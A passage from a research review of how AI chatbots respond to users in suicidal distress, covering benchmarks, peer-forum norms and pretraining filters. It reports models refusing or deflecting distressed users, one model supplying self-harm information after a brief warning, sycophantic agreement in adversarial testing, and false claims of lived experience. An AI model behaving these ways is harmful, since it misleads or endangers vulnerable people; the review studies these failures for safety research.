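The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mainly because its replies often gave no sign of recognizing a crisis. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the lists. Their score shows that a reply can meet the lists, but it doesn't measure how well clinicians would do without seeing them. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

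Each item belongs to one of seven dimensions. The table shows the share of weighted items that models met in each.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
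| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at avoiding mistakes and worst at taking action. Several wrote kind replies that offered little immediate relief, meeting more than 85% of the compassion items but fewer than half of the de-escalation items. De-escalation means giving the person steps that could reduce their distress, such as a simple exercise to get through the next few minutes.

The low score for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot isn't a clinician, matters less. The model that drafted the lists included a disclaimer item in every list, and the clinicians gave these items only about 5% of the total weight. Leaving these items out raises the models' scores by at most four points and doesn't change their ranking.

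Longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and drops to seventh place when scores are adjusted for length. Rein and colleagues think this adjustment overcorrects, because explaining how to reach a crisis line or make a safety plan takes words. Still, 747 words is a lot to read in a crisis, and the scoring has no general penalty for length.

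### Recognizing a crisis without responding fully

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, using a model for the first reading and checking some of its work themselves. The chatbot had encouraged the user to contact some kind of human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Usually the chatbot had given general advice where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, it had suggested human help earlier but not in its final reply, the only one scored. But 8% of the 200 conversations contained no suggestion adequate to the danger, including the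 5.5% of conversations in which the chatbot never suggested human help.

Models also did no better as the danger became more immediate. Average scores were 70.5% for users contemplating harm, 70.0% for those planning it and 71.9% for those acting on it.

The researchers then tested whether models could recognize what their replies had missed. They showed each of 22 models its own reply alongside one that met an item it had missed. When told what the item was, a model could usually identify the reply that met it. But when asked only which reply was better, it usually chose its own. Items that fit this pattern accounted for 85% of the missed weight. Some of this reflects a preference for a familiar style, because models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it. Even so, the result suggests that many omissions occur because models apply a different standard for a good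 reply, not because they are unable to write one.

Claude Fable 5 returned blank text in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to reach the model had applied the filter. Replies were blank in 34.2% of attempts in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning.

### Whether models keep the conversation going

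DistressBench has no separate score for inviting someone to say more. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* does measure this, though only for OLMo-2-32b. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with the model. Each client had a script of seven statements, and each statement introduced one risk factor:

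- a past suicide attempt;
- past suicidal thoughts;
- past self-injury;
- a stay in a psychiatric hospital;
- a diagnosis of depression;
- hopelessness;
- a stressful event, such as losing a job.

The order of the statements differed from client to client. Participants put each statement into their own words, sent it, and marked whether the reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out to someone, gave a specific resource, or invited further discussion. Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out, but only 41% gave a specific resource and 14% invited further discussion.

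The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each element changed over a conversation:

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + β_r + γz + s + u.

Here p is the probability that a reply contains the element, θ is a baseline, β_r depends on the risk factor, and s and u allow for differences between statements and between participants. z is the number of turns so far, measured in standard deviations of about two turns each.

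For invitations to continue, γ was −0.61, so the odds of an invitation fell by about 46% every two turns, and by the seventh turn they were about 16% of their first-turn value. After a statement about past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh. By the same arithmetic, the probability after a statement of hopelessness would fall from 20% to about 4%.

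As a conversation went on, OLMo-2-32b became more likely to name the risk but less likely to ask the person to say more. The odds of naming the risk rose by 62% with every two turns (γ = 0.48). At the start of a conversation, it named the risk 85% of the time after a statement about self-injury but 27% of the time after one about past suicidal thoughts. The change in how often it mentioned specific resources over the conversation was too small to distinguish from chance.

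The study shows that the model withdrew, but it can't show that risk was the reason. Every turn added a risk factor, so risk rose with conversation length, and there were no equally long conversations without risk factors for comparison. The participants also followed their scripts regardless of what the model wrote, so nobody answered its questions, and a model might stop asking for that reason alone. Only one participant rated each reply, although the regression accounts for some people being stricter than others.

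Models differ widely in how often they invite a distressed user to keep talking. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models, and only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further conversation, at a rate of 0.83. The other four did so rarely or never.

### Formulaic replies and missed hints

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Each model answered every message three times. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team of psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems.

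Most replies scored well, but about 27% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to suicidal messages fell in the middle of the scale. It often apologized, wrote that it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and suggested a mental health professional. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues consider such replies safe in the short term but worry that they could make people feel dismissed and less willing to seek help again.

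The default behavior of a company's models can change quickly. The average score on suicidal messages rose from 3.67 for GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, to 4.93 for GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025. The newer model gave more specific resources and simple calming techniques, although it, too, habitually opened by telling people it was glad they had reached out.

Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to 17.5% of the messages about self-harm, the worst result of any model tested. It often began with a brief warning and then supplied the dangerous information. Some of the messages were requests for such information rather than disclosures of distress, so this rate doesn't show how often the model replied harmfully to someone who had only described their feelings.

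All five models had trouble with indirect messages. One person had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o-mini interpreted this as leaving a job and replied with a checklist that included returning company property and booking an exit interview. Yet the same model had labeled the message as suicidal ideation when asked to classify it.

The models also often gave American helplines, although the researchers were working outside the United States. DistressBench wouldn't detect this problem, because its lists of suitable resources are meant for American users.

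### What models assume about the person

A reply can sound empathetic and still misrepresent what someone said. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined whether models explain distress differently when a post includes a detail about the writer's identity. They took 654 suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch that didn't mention the writer's ethnicity, religion, sexuality or similar characteristics, and added a short sentence to the start, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White." Six models replied to each version.

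Adding a sentence that stated the writer's identity made little difference to whether models refused, recognized the risk or gave crisis resources, but it did affect how some of them explained the distress. Gemini 3.8 Flash presented a marginalized identity as a cause in 4.6% of replies, compared with 0.5% for majority identities such as White or Christian. The rate for immigrants was 14%, and it rose to 34% on a second set of posts about self-harm. In one post, the writer was worried about rent. The reply mentioned financial worries when the post began "I'm White" but immigration status instead when it began "I'm an immigrant."

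Models made these assumptions about immigrants but rarely offered them suitable help. Fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants included a resource meant for them, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender writers.

Goel and colleagues point out that such an explanation may be true, since discrimination does contribute to distress, but they object to the model asserting it without asking. GPT-5-nano identified these explanations, and a researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 49. The effect varied between models, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, almost never attributed a writer's distress to their identity.

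However, Phi-4-mini recognized the suicide risk in only about half of its replies, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 96% to 98%. When the posts contained no sentence about identity, Phi-4-mini refused 15.9% of them and Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.2%, compared with 0.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. These refusal rates include both outright refusals and replies so generic that they could follow almost any post. Goel and colleagues studied outright refusals in a separate experiment.

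### What the tests count as good

The tests differ most on what a chatbot should do after expressing sympathy. In the OLMo-2-32b study, inviting the person to continue was one of five elements of an appropriate reply. DistressBench gives much of its credit for suggesting calming steps and suitable services. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave full marks to a reply to a suicidal message only if it also checked for immediate danger, asked whether the person had a crisis plan, and followed up.

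Goel, Nguyen and colleagues took yet another approach in the instructions they developed with a clinician for a second round of their experiment. In a crisis, the model was to provide "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling" in under about 150 words. It was to validate the person's distress, direct them to 988 and someone they trusted, and ask whether they were safe. The instructions ruled out coping exercises, but these could earn credit for de-escalation in DistressBench, so a model that followed one group of clinicians' advice might lose points under another's.

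A similar problem affects the crisis-practice reply suggested earlier, which asks directly about suicide. In the OLMo-2-32b study, it would probably get credit for empathy and for inviting the person to continue. In a single-message DistressBench conversation, it would miss the items on resources and calming steps, because a counselor would wait for the person's answer before offering either. Scoring one reply at a time favors replies that include everything, which may partly explain why longer replies do better.

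Sentio's comparison presents both sides of this disagreement. Continuing to talk could help someone feel supported until they reach another person. But a chatbot has little ability to keep anyone safe, so stopping and firmly directing the person to human help might be more responsible. Sentio concludes that more research is needed to show which approach reduces risk. The French trial described earlier compares similar options, but with clinicians writing the messages.

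### Simulated users and model judges

None of the four tests measured how a distressed person felt or what they did after reading a reply. Clinicians invented or adapted some of the messages, and others came from existing collections. In DistressBench, the user's later messages stay the same whatever the model writes, so a simulated user can't get angry, log off or admit to a plan in response.

Short tests can also miss what happens in long conversations. Scale AI's testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behave badly in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and they succeeded in 18. The most common failure was agreeing with a person in crisis to please them. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this rate isn't an estimate of how often failures occur in ordinary use.

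Three of the tests used models to judge replies. DistressBench has the best evidence that this works. Its panel of three models agreed with individual clinicians more closely (0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those figures are for single items, however, and a reply's total score is only weakly linked to whether a clinician would approve of it. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the items, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't send.

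The ratings in *Between Help and Harm* have less support. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels for types of crisis with those of four human experts, but for its ratings of replies, they measured how consistently it agreed with itself, which doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

### A profile of the current default

If someone writes, "I don't really want to be here anymore, and I haven't told anyone," the results suggest that a typical model would say it was sorry and glad they had reached out, recommend talking to someone they trust or a professional, give the 988 number, and perhaps add coping advice. It probably wouldn't judge them. It might not mention suicide by name, and whether it asked them to say more would depend heavily on the model. This response is a composite, and no test found a default that all models share.

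The table compares this profile with the norms described earlier.

| | Current models | Peer-support forums | Crisis practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Nearly always, sometimes in stock phrases | Brief and informal | Responds to this particular disclosure |
| Personal experience | None to share | Often central to the reply | Left out |
| Suicide risk | Recognition varies widely between models | Open questions about what is wrong | Direct questions about suicidal thoughts and plans |
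| Getting help | Usually suggested, often in general terms | Encouragement to tell someone or see a professional | A safety plan and a direct connection to care |
| Continuing to talk | Common in some models, rare in others | Further replies to the person who posted | Continues until other help is in place |
| Length and pace | About 320 words, covering several things at once | A median of 11 words on r/SuicideWatch | One step at a time, depending on the answer |

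Models resemble peers most in avoiding judgment. The median model scored 98.2% for avoiding shaming or condescension, a level that would satisfy r/SuicideWatch's ban on tough love and guilt-tripping. The tests don't report how often models ask directly about suicide, so the resemblance they show to crisis practice is mainly in the services that models mention.

Many replies are structured more like a self-help article than like either kind of conversation. When a participant in the OLMo-2-32b study wrote that they had just been fired, the model expressed sympathy and then gave eight numbered suggestions, including updating a résumé, making a budget and staying positive. Near the end, it told them that they were not alone, a phrase that can be a peer's whole reply on r/SuicideWatch.

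## How could forum norms become a model's default, and is there evidence that they do?

Forum norms could become a model's default if pretraining taught the model to continue a distressed message as though it were the first post in a forum thread. This is plausible because base models adapt to the kind of page they seem to be continuing. But finished chatbots' replies look more like professional advice than peer support, and they could have come from several other sources.

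### Genres and the replies that go with them

As explained earlier, how a base model continues a distressed post depends on what kind of page the post resembles. If g stands for a kind of page, or genre, a well-trained base model should predict a reply with a probability of roughly

p(reply | post) = Σ_g p(g | post) × p(reply | post, g).

The first factor, the genre's weight, is the probability that a page containing this post belongs to that genre. The second is the probability of the reply within that genre. A community's norm can therefore affect the model's replies only if the model has learned the norm and the community's genre has enough weight for that post.

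By Bayes' rule, the weights depend on two things:

p(g | post) ∝ p(post | g) × p(g).

Here p(g) is the genre's share of the training text, and p(post | g) is how likely such a post is within the genre. Conversations about suicide and self-harm are probably a small fraction of 1% of web text, so p(g) is tiny for crisis forums. But few other pages contain a stranger's first admission of suicidal feelings, so p(post | g) is comparatively large. A very small part of the corpus could therefore have a large effect on how a model replies to such posts.

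Xie and Liang (2021) gave the idea a mathematical basis in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argued that predicting coherent text requires a model to infer a hidden property of the whole document, which they call a concept. They proved that, under certain conditions, this inference lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, and they reproduced the effect in networks trained on a small artificial dataset. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) uses p(concept | prompt) for the counterpart of the genre weight. It also lists the relevant problem of how a model gets its concepts from a real pretraining corpus.

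The formula describes the predictions that training rewards. A network could come close to them without any part that stores a genre or its weight. Exploratory graphs of a small Llama model link suicide cues to forum-style formatting, which fits the account but doesn't confirm it.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model has learned three genres of reply to a disclosure. All the numbers are invented.

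| Genre | Weight | Chance of naming a helpline | Chance of encouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-support forum | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Professional page | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pro-self-harm community | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The chance that the model's reply names a helpline is

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.361,

or about 36%. The chance that it encourages harm is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.066,

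or 6.6%. Peer-support forums have the most weight, but they contribute little to either total. Professional pages account for three-quarters of the helpline mentions, and the pro-self-harm community accounts for about nine-tenths of the encouragement.

If the developers remove the pro-self-harm community from the training data, the weights rise to about 0.67 for peer forums and 0.33 for professional pages. The chance of naming a helpline rises to 40%, and the chance of encouraging harm falls to 0.7%. If they instead keep all the data and use later training to move the weights to 0.05 for peer forums, 0.94 for professional pages and 0.01 for the pro-self-harm community, the chance of encouraging harm falls to almost the same figure, 0.65%, but the chance of naming a helpline rises to 85%.

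The two models are not equally safe, even with equal rates of harm, because the model with the moved weights has still learned how the pro-self-harm community replies. A message that resembles that community's posts could bring those replies back.

The wording of a post can also change the weights. Suppose someone writes in lowercase, apologizes for the wall of text and mentions using a throwaway account. If these features are 20 times as likely on either kind of forum as on a professional page, multiplying the two forum weights by 20 and rescaling gives 0.84 for peer forums, 0.14 for the pro-self-harm community and 0.02 for professional pages. The chance of naming a helpline falls from 36% to 15%, and the chance of encouraging harm rises from 6.6% to 9.2%, although the person is in no more danger than before.

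A long post usually contains more clues to its source than a short sentence, which could come from many kinds of page. Format can be an even stronger clue. Usernames and vote counts suggest a forum, and the markers that a chatbot's software puts around each turn suggest a conversation with an assistant. Such conversations are now their own genre on the web, and pretraining on discussion of AI systems may also affect how a model behaves as an assistant.

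### Whether source cues change what models write

Models can learn to associate a way of writing with a single forum. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 1.63 billion parameters that learned from text labeled with codes for its source or type. Users could steer the model's style by changing the code. According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, the text labeled "Opinion" came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the text labeled "Thought" came from one for passing thoughts. The model could also estimate which source was most likely for a given text, which comes close to measuring a genre's weight.

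Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source cues in more recent models. They pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, with each page's web address placed before its text for the first 90% of training. They then generated 4,096 passages with nothing in front and 4,096 with Wikipedia's address in front. Adding the address lowered the average toxicity score. It also lowered the score, but by less, in a standard model trained without the added addresses.

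The result for the standard model is more relevant because most pretraining doesn't label its sources. That model had evidently learned from ordinary web text to associate Wikipedia's address with a certain kind of writing. Source cues affected accuracy as well as tone. The model trained with addresses answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% after the address of an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

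The toxicity classifier detected insults, obscenity and similar language in passages that weren't replies to anyone. The experiment therefore supports the idea of genre weights but doesn't show that crisis forums have much weight when someone discloses distress. The completion test described earlier offers similar support for self-harm text, since base models produced toxic text far more often after toxic openings than after safe or topical ones.

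The length of a user's message may also matter. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text to study models trained with source labels, and found that the labels made the models worse at inferring hidden properties from short contexts. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) takes this to show that such labels help only when a prompt is long enough to reveal those properties. A one-line disclosure gives a model little information, so the layout around it and the makeup of the corpus may matter more than they would for a long post.

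### Claims of experience that no model has had

When a chatbot tells someone "I've been there too," the claim is false, and developers have no obvious reason to teach it. Such claims are the clearest traces of human peers in models' replies. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call them synthetic lived experience in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, which examines replies to people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. They prompted three models to answer posts from two online communities as a peer would, and closely read 637 of the replies.

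Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, sometimes claimed to have been in similar situations. GPT-4o-mini generally avoided this and wrote that many caregivers share such feelings. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, mostly acknowledged the person's emotions. A few replies fell between claiming personal experience and describing what other caregivers feel. They used the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which makes the model sound like someone with years of experience listening to caregivers. The study doesn't report how often the models made any of these claims.

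Even when prompted to act as peers, the models wrote much less about themselves than people did. Words like "I" and "my" made up about 4.2% of human replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. People also used two to three times as many words about the past as the models did. In one paraphrased example, a caregiver who had moved their father into a care home explained which questions about staffing and medication had mattered. The models tended to recommend contacting a professional without describing what that was like.

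Like the forum slang in the worked example, an instruction to act as a peer gives the peer genre more weight. The study therefore shows that some models have learned how peers claim experience, but not that they make such claims by default. They could have learned the phrases from forums, memoirs, fiction or post-training examples. The differences between the models suggest that later training suppresses these claims to different degrees, although the models also differ in size and pretraining data.

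### How default replies differ from peers' replies

In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the default because they gave models only a post, without instructions. They used 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, including r/SuicideWatch, and compared the models' replies with 138,758 comments by people. Most of their results are for GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, but Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

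GPT-4-Turbo used 70% fewer first-person singular pronouns and 62% fewer words about the past than people did, but about three times as many words about health. It was also more formal, and its replies were more alike. When people asked about others' experiences with a medication, it sometimes wrote that, as an AI, it had no such experiences, then listed benefits and side effects.

The researchers also read 50 of the posts with their replies. People asked clarifying and follow-up questions, while the model acknowledged the problem and moved on to structured guidance, often in bullet points. This counts against forum norms as the source of the default, because asking questions and continuing to talk with the person who posted are central to peer support. Each model had only one turn, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because a first reply can be a question. Most of the models in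 Sentio's comparison also rarely invited further conversation.

However, a model can learn only from the forum text that developers keep. Rules like Dolma's would delete most short comments, including most short questions, and keep long comments full of advice. A model trained on the remaining text could pick up habits from forums and still ask fewer questions than forum members do. The lack of questions is therefore stronger evidence that models don't copy peer support faithfully than that forums don't influence them at all.

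Other findings suggest that professional pages shape the default. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) reports that participants often saw models default to words like "patient" and "compliance", where peer workers would say "service user" and "choice". These are participants' impressions rather than word counts, but they are consistent with the increase in health vocabulary that Saha and colleagues measured.

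A clinical psychologist on Saha's team also rated 100 of the models' replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 5.00 for factual accuracy, 2.64 for responding to the details of the person's situation and 1.82 for emotional attunement. An automated classifier, by contrast, scored GPT-4-Turbo's replies as 19% more empathetic than people's. An advice page can likewise be accurate and full of sympathetic words without responding to a particular person's situation.

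GPT-4o's replies to r/SuicideWatch posts were less uniform. Shimgekar and colleagues found that it didn't always recommend crisis resources when a post mentioned earlier attempts. When given only the post, it sometimes continued the conversation without suggesting professional help. A fixed rule to add a helpline wouldn't produce this pattern. The pattern could arise if the model weights genres differently depending on each post's wording, or if post-training taught it to judge each case individually.

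Given these comparisons, peer-support norms are unlikely to be the main source of the default. The comparisons are much weaker evidence against pretraining as a whole, because the pretraining data also includes professional pages.

### What training on forum replies changes

Two experiments described earlier trained models directly on forum replies. They give some idea of how much the models' usual replies differed from forum replies beforehand, and how much training can change the models' replies.

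*Aligning with Lived Experience* introduced COPES, a dataset of 4,455 Reddit posts, each with a model reply based on comments that members had upvoted. To score a language model, the researchers split its replies into separate coping suggestions and checked how many closely matched suggestions that peers had made on similar posts. After training on COPES, two small general-purpose models improved, Qwen 3-4B from 0.30 to 0.48 and Gemma-4-E4B from 0.32 to 0.50. MediPhi, a medical model, started at 0.46 and barely improved.

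If forums had already shaped the advice of the general-purpose models, training on forum advice would probably have changed it less. But a model could have learned from forums and still score low, because the measure covers only suggestions and can miss validation and personal stories, which are a large part of peer support. Peers also give one another very different advice, which limits how high any score could go.

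COPES used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to combine the upvoted comments on each post into a single reply, and to write the bad replies that the models learned to avoid. The models therefore learned forum advice largely in another model's words. They improved most on posts about finding meaning in a difficult situation.

*LLUMI* trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 42,503 pairs of posts and upvoted comments from r/SuicideWatch. It then trained the model on 4,390 pairs of preferred and less preferred replies. In some of these pairs, the preferred reply was a popular human comment and the less preferred one was the model's own, which should have pushed the model toward writing like a forum member.

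The resulting model scored 0.975 for formality, compared with 0.528 for the forum comments and 0.626 for GPT-5-nano. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained as an assistant and may have kept some of the style from that training. The popular comments may also have been more carefully written than most. A model can learn from thousands of forum replies and still write more formally than forum users, so the formal tone of today's chatbots doesn't rule out forum influence.

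Crowdworkers then rated replies from the forum, an OpenAI model and the new model. On a five-point scale, they gave the new model 4.36 for empathy and 4.04 for practical guidance, compared with 2.93 and 2.28 for the forum comments. The team turned the ratings into 675 new preference pairs and trained the model again. Its average reply grew from 239 words to 331.

### Other possible sources

That last result is direct evidence for a rival explanation, that raters' preferences shape the default. Raters who compare a polished reply with a forum comment mostly favor the polished one, so training on their choices moves a model away from forum style even if pretraining taught it that style. In a separate part of the *LLUMI* study, people preferred model-revised versions of Reddit comments to the originals 83.7% of the time. These raters were not in crisis and might choose differently if they were.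 Companies may also instruct their raters differently.

The default may also come from the helpline notices in public writing discussed earlier. In the worked example, professional pages produced most of the helpline mentions despite having less than a third of the weight. If such notices are the source, the default comes from pretraining but not from conversation norms.

Written company policies explain the details of models' responses to distressed users better than forum norms do. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recommend particular services in particular countries, which is more than a model could learn from most web pages. Policies can also explain why companies' models differ so much in how often they invite people to keep talking. The companies can all draw on much of the same public web, so later training probably accounts for much of the difference, although their licensed data may differ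 too.

Refusal training best explains replies that turn people away. When people described their struggles in detail and asked how to cope, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes replied, "I'm unable to provide the help that you need," and recommended a professional or a family member. Saha and colleagues think the models' frequent warnings about being an AI come from moderation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. Forum members don't call themselves AI systems, so these warnings can't be a peer norm, though later models could have learned them from chatbot replies that people posted online.

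Models also seem to handle some crises better than others. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models in six kinds of simulated crisis. The models did best on depression and suicide, where 76.7% and 65.9% of replies, respectively, improved the situation. The study suggests that models have had more training on crises that are explicit and have established clinical protocols. But pretraining could produce the same pattern, because the web probably contains more careful writing about depression and suicide than about, say, psychosis that a chatbot has made worse.

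These explanations can be true at the same time. A policy's wording may come from safe-messaging guidelines, and raters may prefer replies that resemble the health pages they trust.

### How researchers could tell the sources apart

The possible sources lead to different predictions about the base model, and about which change to training would alter the finished model's replies.

| Main source | Likely replies from the base model | Change that should alter the finished model |
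|---|---|---|
| Forum norms | Personal, informal replies and questions, even without a forum layout | Removing support threads from pretraining |
| Helpline notices and advice pages | Notices and structured advice | Removing or rewording those pages in pretraining |
| Company policies | No preference for the company's chosen services or wording | Rewriting the policy and repeating post-training |
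| Raters' preferences | Shorter, less polished replies | Using raters who prefer something else |
| Refusal training | Few refusals | Changing which messages the model learns to refuse |

The easiest test is to compare the base and finished versions of a model. *Gemma Needs Help* made this comparison for emotional language, collecting 50 continuations of each reply opening from every model.

For crisis replies, researchers could give each version the first few words of a sympathetic opening and count how often it goes on to ask a question, name a helpline, give advice or claim personal experience. The test would need several openings and page layouts because the opening hints at the genre. For example, "I'm so sorry you're going through this" sounds more like an assistant than "god, same" does. As with Olmo 3, the test should also use base models saved before midtraining.

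If a base model already gave the same reply as the finished model, post-training couldn't be the only source of that reply. If the base model gave a very different reply, post-training must have changed it, but finding out whether policies, raters or refusal training caused the change would require comparing versions saved at different points during post-training.

Researchers can also search the training data of an open model for the source of a phrase. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds long passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its trillions of tokens of training text. If OLMo-2-32b often used an unusual sentence of reassurance, a search could show whether the sentence came from forum threads, health pages or example conversations.

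The tool is much less useful for tracing a norm, because exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this with computer code in which the researchers had renamed some elements. *OLMoTrace* did better than another method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored at least 29.7 points lower on a measure of how highly the true source was ranked. In supportive language, a phrase like "You are not alone" is so common that a match is little evidence of where a model learned it, and a paraphrased story of recovery might match nothing.

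OLMo-2-32b's most worrying behavior, that it stopped inviting people to say more, is even harder to trace because researchers can't search for the source of a sentence the model didn't write. They could search the model's public training data for exchanges in which the person replying backs away from someone at risk, and compare how often this happens in the web pages and in the post-training examples. A higher rate in one of them would suggest, but not prove, that the behavior came from there.

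Only the controlled pretraining experiment outlined at the start could show that forum conversations cause a default. It would be expensive, but a preliminary version needn't be. Gao and colleagues have released their models, data and code, so researchers could precede the same disclosure with a support forum's address, a hospital's address or no address, and compare the replies. If the forum's address produced more personal stories and questions, the model would have learned a way of answering distress specific to forums. If the replies with no address resembled the forum's, that way of answering would also be the base model's default, and researchers would still need to test whether it persists after post-training.

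## What does filtering self-harm text out of pretraining achieve?

The worked example above assumed a filter that removed only the pro-self-harm community from the training data. Real filters miss some harmful threads and remove some supportive ones. Experiments on other kinds of harmful text suggest that filtering is better at keeping facts out of a model than at changing how it behaves. None of these experiments measured replies to distressed users, so applying their results to crisis conversations is an inference.

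### How the four kinds of filter work

The simplest filter checks each page's web address against a list of blocked sites and drops any match without reading the text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxicity of the Commons* that this can reduce pornography but doesn't directly address other offensive text. Blocking whole sites also can't separate communities that share a platform, as recovery and pro-anorexia users did on Tumblr.

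Word-list filters remove text that contains listed terms. The C4 dataset, for example, excludes every page with even one word from a public list of obscene terms. Such lists ignore context. Arnett and colleagues found that, in one collection of historical newspapers, a listed insult always referred to a female dog or another animal.

A document classifier is a model that reads a whole page and estimates the probability that it is harmful. The developer removes the page if

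p(harmful | page) > t,

where t is a threshold. Lowering t catches more harmful pages but also discards more harmless ones. A classifier can in principle tell a prevention page from a thread that encourages suicide, even if they share most of their vocabulary. But it gives one verdict per page, so a thread in which one person encourages suicide and ten argue against it must stay or go as a whole.

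The classifier's verdict also depends on the standard it has learned. *Safety Pretraining* scores pages from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5. A page scores 4 if it encourages self-harm, 3 if it briefly mentions self-harm, and 1 if it only casually mentions a stressful topic. By this standard, almost no honest account of recovery would count as fully safe.

A token-level filter makes a separate decision about each word or part of a word. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built one to find medical text. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. They then tried two ways of treating the flagged tokens. One replaces them with a placeholder. The other, called loss masking, leaves them in place for the model to read but doesn't train the model to produce them.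 In terms of the training objective, each token gets a weight mₜ:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other.

Suppose a thread contains a disclosure, a reply that encourages suicide and a reply that persuades the person to call a friend. If the filter flags only the first reply, loss masking trains the model to write the second, with the whole exchange as context. A document classifier would have to keep or discard all three messages.

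The table shows what each filter would probably do to three kinds of text. These outcomes are inferences from how the filters work.

| Filter | Recovery post describing a relapse | Prevention page | Pro-self-harm thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address list | Stays unless its site is blocked | Almost always stays | Goes if its site is on the list |
| List of obscene words | Goes if the writer swears | Stays | Often stays |
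| List of self-harm terms | Probably goes | Probably goes, because it repeats the standard terms | May stay if members use coded spellings |
| Document classifier | Goes if the threshold is strict | Usually stays | Usually goes, but a warm tone may hide it |
| Token-level filter | Mostly stays, perhaps without the relapse | Mostly stays | Loses explicit passages, may keep kind replies that accept a plan |

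Harmful replies are hardest to filter out when they are kind. A classifier trained to find instructions, insults or unusual spellings would miss a comment that wishes someone peace in whatever they decide, because the comment contains none of these.

### Removing knowledge and removing a way of replying

Developers might filter self-harm text to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, such as instructions, or a way of replying, such as treating a plan to die as the person's own business. The evidence that filtering works is much stronger for knowledge than for ways of replying.

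In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did poorly on questions about the subject but kept their unrelated abilities. They still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training could withstand. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

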